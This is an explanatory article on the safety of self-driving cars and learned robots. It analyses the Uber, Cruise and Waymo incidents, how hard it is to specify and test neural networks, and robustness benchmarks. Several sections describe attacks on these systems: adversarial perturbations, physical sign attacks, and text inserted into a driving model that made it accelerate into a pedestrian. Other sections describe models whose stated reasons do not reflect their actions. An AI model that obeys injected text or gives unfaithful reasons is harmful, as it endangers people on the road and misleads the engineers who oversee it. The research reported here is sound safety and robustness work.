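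At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or build up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had introduced this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent a collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

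The one-second delay probably mattered less than the software's earlier mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had begun braking immediately, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph within its braking limits, or about 17 mph without the limit on how quickly braking could build up. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. Within its braking limits, and with half a second to respond, it could have stopped in about 52 metres, but the software was predicting that Herzberg would follow her lane.

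Perception contributed to the failure by changing its label for Herzberg. Engineers usually give labeling to a learned classifier, and a more consistent one might have prevented the crash. But the sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds, and a rule that predicted her movement from her positions alone would not have needed a label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that the new rule would have helped, because Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash and had also improved object recognition.

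The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate handling of safety risks among the contributing factors.

### San Francisco, 2023: moving after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

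Cruise (2024) released an investigation of a collision involving one of its cars, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software selected its response to a collision according to the type of impact. It misclassified this one as a side collision, so it began a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

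The perception system gave an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of someone so close. How the software classified her made no difference at this stage. Exponent found that, after a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles the same way as a pedestrian. The rule was at fault because it let the car move based on a doubtful estimate. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car's recent data indicated that another vehicle had probably hit a pedestrian, whom the software had then lost track of. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

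The software could have recognised the danger earlier. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner had categories for both, but it compared each path only with the car's own and did not check whether two other road users might collide. Cruise redacted much of the technical detail, so it is unclear how much of this planning was hand-written.

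Koopman's account also includes a case where a written rule might have improved on a learned component. Before the Nissan hit her, the pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed, because a trained model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the planner had treated that law as a constraint, the car would probably have been going more slowly when she landed in front of it.

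Some cruder safeguards did help. The software was no longer reliably recognising a person, but it treated whatever occupied the road ahead as possibly being one and began an emergency stop. The braking command came only a quarter of a second before impact. The dragging ended after the software detected one wheel turning out of step with the others and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check worked without anyone needing to foresee a trapped pedestrian, because it responded to a physical sign that many different problems could produce. That probably makes such a check less brittle than a rule for a particular kind of collision.

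### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking for help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also request confirmation before crossing. So many cars requested it at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cites local reports of blocked intersections. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

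A check that is sensible for each car can work well in a small power cut but overwhelm the people who answer requests in a large one, when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason. Suppose 20 people each take half a minute to answer a request, so that together they can handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and the next car has to wait five minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's account fits the pattern. The company says that it adopted the checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had been effective in smaller outages.

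The cars crossed many dark signals successfully, so perception was probably not the main problem. But Waymo does not explain what causes a car to send a request, and low confidence in a learned component may have triggered some of the requests. No one can calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings without also knowing how many cars got stuck. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society urged Waymo to disclose much more about this and other incidents.

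Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In effect, the company has added another exception to the list. That should help in the next power cut, but another event that confuses many cars at once, such as a sudden evacuation, could produce the same queue.

### When stopping is the wrong response

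One advantage of hand-written systems is that an engineer can write an explicit test for a missing rule and make the system stop when no rule applies. MYCIN did something like this when it replied "unrecognized response". Similarly, engineers generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure, according to a second Fortune article on the power cut (Fortune, 2025). In a warehouse, a robot that halts when it meets something unfamiliar will usually cause nothing worse than a delay.

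The test does not help if a rule applies but is a bad one. The Uber software always had a rule for Herzberg, because it had a prediction for objects classed as "other". MYCIN had a matching rule for cholera. After the collision in San Francisco, the Cruise software wrongly detected a side impact, and it had a rule for side impacts.

A program can also compare what it predicted with what happened. Suppose a delivery robot's planner lists the conditions and effects of each action, and the listed effect of pushing a door is that the door is open. Someone then fits a spring that closes the door again. The robot pushes the door, turns round to pick up a parcel, and finds the door shut. It can detect that its prediction was wrong, but if it replans with the same list of actions, it will again start by pushing the door. To get through, it needs a new fact (the door closes by itself) and perhaps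 a new action (holding the door open). Without them, it can repeat the attempt indefinitely or give up.

A warehouse robot that cannot handle a situation can stop more safely than a car in traffic. A car might stop in its lane just beyond the crest of a hill on a fast road, where drivers behind can see it from only 80 metres away. A driver who arrives at 65 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared would hit it at about 45 mph. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station is also dangerous, even if every other road user behaves correctly. The industry's term for the state a car should reach after a failure is "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, which need not be the one with the least risk.

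Cruise probably had its cars pull over after a minor collision because they had already come into conflict with San Francisco officials by obstructing traffic and emergency crews. Staying still was the safest response with a person under the car, but cars that did so during the power cut added to the congestion. Engineers therefore need separate rules for whether and where to stop, and they face the qualification problem again when they write them. Slowing down is not always enough either. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 because, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), its software could recognise a flooded road and slow the car but still let it drive into the water.

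McCarthy thought that MYCIN performed reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. Uber, Cruise and Waymo also relied on people to supply what the software lacked. Uber's software didn't alert the operator when its one-second delay began, although the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Waymo's cars blocked the road while they waited for an answer.

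## Why is it hard to specify a trained network or explain what it did?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost second by second because Uber's software had recorded each label and predicted path. Engineers could then find and change the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. If a single network had turned the sensor data straight into a brake command, there might have been no such record, and there would have been no such rule. People usually call this opacity, a word that covers three separate problems. Nobody can write down exactly what a perception network should compute, the usual measures of how well developers have tested their code mean little for a network, and an explanation of what a network did may not give the real cause.

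### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

The specification for the parked van is simply that the car must be able to stop within 6 metres. The equivalent for the detector would be a condition on pixels that is true when the image contains a pedestrian and false otherwise. A high-definition image has about 2 million pixels with three colour values each, so the condition would have to classify lists of about 6 million numbers. Defining a pedestrian as something with a head, arms and legs doesn't help, because each of those would need its own definition in pixels, and only a shoe and a sleeve may be visible when a child is behind a van.

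Developers use examples instead. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in many images, and training fits the network to the boxes. Labelling instructions can settle awkward cases, such as a mannequin or a reflection in a shop window, but they work only for readers who already know what a person looks like.

Engineers can still require the detector to find 99.9% of the labelled pedestrians in a test set, or require that a slight change in brightness never makes it miss a pedestrian it had detected. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove properties like the second. But neither requirement determines whether a new pattern of pixels is a person, so engineers have no complete specification to verify the network against.

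Flaws in the examples therefore become flaws in the specification. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, examined DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions and answers. For questions about how the car would move next, the answer was "going straight" about 79% of the time. A model that always gave this answer would match most of these examples without using the image. Gaps in the examples are also hard to find. An engineer can notice a missing clause by reading a written requirement, but would have to think of wheelchair users before checking whether a million images include them.

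### Why one image can run all the code

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested hand-written code by its branch coverage, the percentage of possible outcomes of its either-or decisions that occurred during testing. The occlusion rule from the parked-van example either slows the car or leaves its speed alone. A test with the car 15 metres away covers slowing, and a test with the car 5 metres away covers leaving the speed alone. Full coverage does not show that the rule is right, but when coverage is low, engineers can see exactly which behaviour is untested.

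A typical network layer performs the calculation

*y = max(0, Wx + b)*

where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* and *b* hold the weights, and *max* replaces negative results with zero. The network performs much the same multiplications layer after layer, whatever the image shows. One photograph of an empty road therefore runs practically all the code, and branch coverage is close to 100% before the tests have included a single pedestrian.

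Testers can instead treat every *max* as a decision and count how many of the network's units their tests have switched on. This is a little more informative, but a unit that is on has no agreed meaning, and combinations of units matter more than individual ones. A network with only 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns. Many of them can never occur, but no test set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

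Safety engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, to find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. They can trace Autoware's named parameter for pedestrian speed this way, but not a network's weights, because the weights that help slow the car beside a van may also help it recognise lorries or stay in its lane. Engineers who retrain a network because it missed a child can't tell from the changed weights what else they have altered, so they have to repeat their other tests. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* that when an unusual case makes a learned system fail, the reason is often hard to find.

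### Heat maps that ignore the network

One way to look for the reason is a heat map, which marks the pixels that influenced the output most. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the "pedestrian" score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential pixels red. If the red area covers the child beside the van, those pixels strongly influenced the score, but this does not prove that the network recognised the child.

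In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal as the network loses its trained weights. The simple maps and those from a method called GradCAM did change, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when all the weights were random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test, which compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

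According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the methods that failed are essentially edge detectors, and passing the test is only a minimum requirement. An outline of a child looks like a good explanation whatever the network did with the child's pixels.

A heat map that passes testing can help engineers discover that a network relies on the wrong part of an image. In a safety argument, it can support the claim that they looked for such errors and corrected the ones they found. It is weak evidence that the network will recognise the next child it encounters, because it covers only one image and shows which pixels were influential, not what the network computed from them.

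### Learning to brake from the brake light

A network can rely on the wrong cue and still imitate its examples almost perfectly. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a network that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that turns the light on.

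Suppose the recordings contain 36,000 images, one every tenth of a second for an hour, and the driver brakes 100 times. A network that brakes whenever the light is on differs from the driver only when the driver starts or stops braking. That happens in about 200 images, so the network matches the driver more than 99% of the time. When the network drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so the network does not brake. The light then stays off, and the car never brakes.

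de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that imitation learners can perform worse when they receive more information. They found this in several control tasks and in realistic driving. In the dashboard example, covering the light would help, because the network would have to find its cues on the road. More recordings of the same kind would not, because the light and the braking would go together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene, either by letting the learner act and observing the results or by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives another name for the mistake, the "latching problem", because the learner latches on to its own history.

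Driving models built on language models can make a similar mistake. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of such a model, some of which wrote out their reasoning before planning the next three seconds. In simulation, a version with camera images and written reasoning scored 92.4. A version with neither, using only the car's speed, past positions and route, scored 92.5. Removing this information while keeping the images and reasoning lowered the score to 79.2. These results partly reflect the test, since a car's recent motion is often enough to predict a sensible path for three seconds. But a model that plans without using the images cannot react to a child who has just stepped into the road.

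### Models that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and generates both text about the scene and a planned path. The text might read "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", which is much easier to understand than a heat map. But the text explains the car's behaviour only if it describes the scene correctly and the path depends on the text.

Xie and colleagues' benchmark, DriveBench, tests whether models' answers to driving questions depend on the image. It tests 12 vision-language models with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and with no image. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the image was black. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, its accuracy was 59.0% with the image and 59.5% without.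 These questions included each object's position and the camera that showed it, which was often enough for a plausible guess. Other models did need the image. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60% to 23.5% on the same multiple-choice questions.

DriveBench shows that a model can give a sensible answer without using the scene, but it is limited evidence about current driving systems. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, another language model graded the open-ended answers, and none of the tested models was driving. Newer models seem to use the images more. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited camera images to erase objects that three driving models had named in their reasons. The models' new reasons no longer mentioned those objects.

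The reasons a driving model gives for its actions can still be wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, and judged 50 of the stated reasons unreliable. In 43 of those, the scene did not support the reason. One of them gave "the lead vehicle" as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the share of unreliable reasons in ordinary driving may differ.

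A model's stated reason may be true and still have no effect on the path it plans. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Researchers can test for this dependence by replacing the text and checking whether the path changes. When Song and colleagues replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

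Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran such tests on ORION, another open driving model, whose stated intentions about speed usually matched its motion. They took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the planned distance at 82% of the steps, but apparently not because of the text's meaning. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated many times, had nearly twice the effect.

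Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, slowed the simulated vehicle when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road. After six seconds, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position. The simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made its vision less reliable and the text more influential than usual. Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect in real recordings, where changing the meaning of Alpamayo's text altered its path by at most a fifth as much as blacking out its cameras did. For ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally mattered more than changing its meaning.

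Agreement between text and path is therefore a poor guide to whether one causes the other. On one dataset, AutoVLA went left or right as its text described in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on its path. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. That figure may understate how often Alpamayo's path matched its text, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. If the text is "nudge left" and the lane bends right, a correct path can end on the right. Yu and colleagues took the lane into account and found that the path matched the text in 74 of the 100 cases with a reliable reason.

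Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Further training of the Alpamayo models often improved their planned paths while their stated reasons stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues then rewarded a model for giving reasons consistent with the scene, one another and the action, and the model responded better to rare, artificially created scenes. But they acknowledge that a model could pass these consistency checks and still compute its action without using the stated reasons. Chembu (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no correlation across models between answering questions about causes correctly and predicting accurate paths.

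A model that acts on its stated reasons is easier to explain, but a false reason can then cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the text had no effect.

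Stated reasons are probably most useful in a safety argument as a source of warnings. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 reliable reasons, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it did not match the text, but in only 2 of the 74 where it did. Checking for mismatches could catch some dangerous plans, but it would also raise false alarms and miss unsafe plans that match the text. Without evidence from interventions, the text should not be treated as an explanation of why the car moved.

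### Checking the steps in between

Engineers can also make a network produce intermediate outputs that they can check, so that they do not have to rely on an explanation of the whole network. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) describes this approach at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. If a truck fails to move at a green light, engineers can check whether the system detected the light, read its colour correctly, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made the wrong final decision. Bagnell says that if a network has no such internal divisions, engineers can only find more training data, retrain, and hope to become confident that they have solved the problem.

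Separate checks can also reduce testing. Suppose engineers want to cover 50 kinds of traffic-light view and 50 kinds of behaviour by other drivers. Testing the two predictions separately takes 100 cases, while testing every combination takes 2,500. Bagnell claims the saving is exponential, because each further factor multiplies the number of combinations. This is reasonable if the factors don't interact, but a lorry that blocks the view of the light affects both predictions. Bagnell was writing for the company that sells the system, and the article gives no measurements of the saving.

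Intermediate outputs, such as a list of objects, are stronger evidence than stated reasons if the planner receives nothing else. A planner that works only from the list cannot react to a child missing from it, so engineers know that the omission mattered. In an end-to-end system, the planner may also receive features not on the list. Engineers then have to alter an entry to test whether the plan depends on the list, just as researchers test written reasons by altering the text.

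In a safety argument, these outputs let engineers support a narrow claim with a measured error rate, such as how often the system misreads a traffic light. They don't explain why the system made an error. Bagnell concedes that a person may report "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why, and that engineers likewise cannot look arbitrarily deep into a learned system.

### Can people understand a large set of rules?

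Decisions made by hand-written rules are easier to explain, because a program can log the rules it applied and so record the actual steps that led to each decision. In Herzberg's case, such a log might show that the software classed her as "other" and therefore predicted that she would stay still. Engineers can use the log to show that a particular fault caused a failure and that they have removed that fault.

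The log does not show what the rules will do next. Rules interact, as the exceptions to a green light do, so someone who understands each of 1,000 rules still has almost half a million pairs to consider. The log also does not show which rules are missing, such as one for jaywalkers in Uber's software.

ACAS X shows that being able to read a system can help little in checking it. An engineer can read any entry in its table, but nobody could have found the billions of questionable advisories that way. To find them, Jeannin and colleagues needed a precise condition for a safe advisory, one that a computer could check. A pedestrian detector is harder to check mainly because nobody can state the corresponding condition for an image.

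## How do learned drivers and robots behave when conditions change?

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian in pixels can still count how often a detector misses one. They run it on thousands of labelled images that it did not see in training and report the percentage it gets right. That percentage is an average over all the kinds of image in the test, weighted by how common each kind is:

*average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ*

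Here *p* is the share of images of one kind and *e* is the error rate on that kind, so that kind adds *p* × *e* to the average error. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pedestrian images shows someone in a wheelchair and the detector misses all of them. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error, so a detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians could still miss every one in a wheelchair. Training does little to correct this, because the loss it reduces is usually averaged in the same way.

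A large fleet regularly encounters rare inputs. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week (*PE25013 Open Resume*). At that rate, something that happens once in a million miles happens about twice a week.

Some changes, such as snow, a new camera or a new city, alter most of the images a car receives, so engineers can collect examples and measure the effect. A rare situation, such as a mattress falling off a car, may be missing from any test set of practical size. Someone who alters a road sign to deceive a car is looking for an input that makes the network fail, however rarely it occurs naturally.

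### How a network can be confident and wrong

Many classifiers end by converting a raw score *z* for each category into numbers that add up to 1:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))*

Suppose the categories are vehicle, pedestrian and fixed obstacle. For a clear image of a lorry, the scores are 10, 6 and 5, and the formula gives "vehicle, 0.98". For a mattress in mid-air, which resembles none of the three, the scores might be −10, −14 and −15. The formula again gives "vehicle, 0.98", because it uses only the differences between the scores, so the result doesn't show that the mattress matched every category poorly.

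Engineers can add a category for "none of these", but the network learns it from whichever examples they chose for training. Many detectors score each category separately instead. An unfamiliar object can then score low in every category, in which case the software usually discards it and the planner receives no record of it.

Engineers can also use images they already have to calibrate a network, which means adjusting its scores so that detections scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. After a distribution shift, detections with the same score may be right only half the time, and engineers can't tell this from the output.

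### How small errors grow

Testing a driving network on recordings also hides errors that build up when the network controls the car. Suppose the network steers half a degree to the right of its correct course on a straight road. Every recorded image comes from a car near the middle of its lane, so the network makes the same small error each time and scores well. In a closed-loop test, where the system's actions change what it sees next, the car drifts 17 centimetres a second at 20 metres per second. If it has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the line in less than five seconds. The network may not steer back, because it trained on few images taken near the line.

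A short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose a network has a probability *ε* of making a mistake at each step while its situation is familiar, and never recovers after a mistake. A mistake at the first of *T* steps spoils all *T* of them, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

*εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2*

If the network makes ten decisions a second with an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of bad steps in a one-minute drive is 18 in the worst case. It would be 0.06 if each mistake affected only its own step. Most drivers, human or not, recover from most mistakes, so the true number lies between the two. But because the worst case grows with the square of the length of the drive, a low error rate on recordings is weak evidence of good driving.

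### Bad weather, broken cameras and altered signs

Researchers usually test the effect of bad conditions by degrading recorded images by computer, because they then know the right answer for each image and can control how severe the damage is. DriveBench used this method, and several of the same researchers applied it to detection in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They tested 33 networks that combine a car's camera images into a view from above. The eight kinds of damage included fog, snow, darkness, motion blur and the loss of a camera, each at three levels of severity. They also tested how networks that use both cameras and lidar perform when one of the sensors fails completely.

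Networks that did better on clean images generally did better on degraded ones too. Training on other data beforehand made networks more robust, and so did using a longer sequence of past images. This suggests that ordinary progress in perception carries over at least partly to bad conditions. The evidence is limited because computer-made fog is only a filter over an image taken in good weather, whereas in real fog other drivers would also drive differently.

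A neural network that tolerates random damage to an image may still be fooled by deliberate changes. The effect of a small change to an image is approximately the sum of the changes to its pixel values, each multiplied by the network's sensitivity to that value. Random changes raise some terms and lower others, so they mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes that all push the output in the same direction. For an image of 6 million values, this approximation makes the chosen changes about 2,400 times as powerful as random ones of the same size, because a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms.

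Laboratory studies have repeatedly shown that markings on a traffic sign can make a research network misread or miss it. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025). Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system. But they did not carry over reliably to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the laboratory work had implied.

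Wang and colleagues think one important reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool the network in every image as the car approaches. If each image independently had a 90% chance of fooling it, the chance of fooling it 30 times in a row would be about 4%. Successive images are similar, so the real chance is higher, but the memory still makes it harder to hide a sign. It does not make the network itself harder to fool, and the system may also keep a fake sign in memory.

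### Moving a robot's camera

Researchers test robots that handle objects under changed conditions more systematically than they test cars. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models now complete about 98% of these tasks, but the test scenes are very similar to the demonstrations the models learned from.

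*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) tests models by changing the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. *DIVA* (2026), which uses the test, lists 10,030 variants. Under the official rules, a model trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

*RoboSeed* (October 2026) reported that a model called ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the standard tasks. The same trained model completed 80.03% of the variants, so its failure rate rose from about 1 in 31 to 1 in 5. Its success rate was still about 95% under new lighting and 94% with new backgrounds, but moving the camera or the arm lowered it much more.

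*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which introduces a model called MCF-Proto, gives a plausible reason why learned robots can fail when the camera or the arm's starting position changes. If the camera moves left, a cup appears further right in the image, but the arm should still make the same movement. If the arm starts somewhere else, the cup stays where it was, but the arm needs a different movement. A network that has learned to connect images with movements in one fixed arrangement gets both cases wrong. MCF-Proto describes its movements relative to a coordinate frame that depends on what it observes, which compensates for part of the change.

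*ΔWAM* (2026) introduces another model, which reached 87.8% on the variants and 98.2% on the standard tasks. The table compares the three models on the most informative changes.

| Change | Variants | MCF-Proto | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,599 | 69.7% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 1,550 | 66.0% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 80.1% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

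ΔWAM has nearly solved the problem of changed starting positions, but it still fails about 40% of the time when the camera is moved. The best competing model in the same comparison failed in about 24% of the camera variants. Newer models hold up better overall, but even ΔWAM fails nearly seven times as often on the variants as on the standard tasks.

The overall scores also hide large weaknesses, as the average for the pedestrian detector did. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that ranked fourth out of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus, but whose success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Someone who chose it for its overall rank and then mounted the camera slightly differently would have a robot that failed most of its tasks.

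The good results on wording are harder to interpret, because the reworded instructions ask for the same task and a robot that ignored them and repeated its usual movements would also do well. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests for this kind of memorisation by making larger changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models' success rates fell from over 90% on the standard tasks to zero. Some models still made grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and meaningless instructions did not change what they did. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer results on LIBERO-Plus don't show whether this has improved, because rewording an instruction is a much easier test than changing its meaning.

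All of these tests take place in simulation, and their designers chose how far to move the camera or the arm. *RoboSeed* warns that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so a lower score on one does not prove that the model is especially weak there.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A system that could tell when its input was unfamiliar could slow down or ask for help. Low confidence is the simplest warning sign, but it would have missed the mattress. Engineers can also program the system to raise an alarm when the numbers inside the network are far from those that the training images produced, or they can train several networks and have the system raise an alarm when the networks disagree.

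Each method of detecting novelty catches some kinds and misses others. A network's internal values mainly preserve information that was useful for its training task, so two very different objects can produce nearly the same values. Networks trained on the same recordings can also share the same gap and all give the same wrong answer.

False alarms limit all of these methods. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. If 1 image in 100,000 is unfamiliar, one arrives about every three hours, after roughly 1,000 false alarms. Engineers can require the alarm to last for many images before the car reacts, but the car may have less than a second to react when a child steps out from behind a van. Cars that ask for help too often also cause trouble, as Waymo's did in the 2025 power cut.

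However much these methods improve, a detector can be reliable only for the kinds of novelty that its designers assumed or tested. It has to accept, rather than flag, many images that differ from every training image, or the car would never move. Some of these images may show a new danger, and nobody can tell which ones from the training data, because it contains no examples of them.

Sometimes a familiar image calls for a new response. An empty junction is a common sight, and the car may usually go. But if a police officer has just told the car to wait and a passing lorry then hides the officer, the car should stay where it is, even though the junction looks the same as any other empty one.

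### Waymo's recalls

A Waymo car made this mistake on May 8, 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news item based on the company's filing, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view and adds that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

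Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the sizes of the two November 2026 recalls, and Waymo's earlier NHTSA filings give the sizes of the others. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* gives the number of collisions that led to the first recall in the table.

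| Filed | Number | Vehicles | Problem | Reported events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar objects | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions |
| May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded lanes | 1 event described |
| July 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones | 13 events described |
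| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 11 events, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 1 collision described |

These recalls are evidence about whole vehicles rather than their neural networks. In its filings on school buses, flooding and work zones, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form blank, and it did not specify in its descriptions of the defects whether a learned or a hand-written component failed.

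The school bus problem is the most fully described. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars have features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features did not cause the problem until the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The roads and buses had not changed, but an older part of the software went wrong when engineers changed the predictions it received.

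This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from before November 15. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 violations by December 1 and Atlanta's schools knew of six. Waymo finished installing its fix on November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened later.

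The regulator therefore opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

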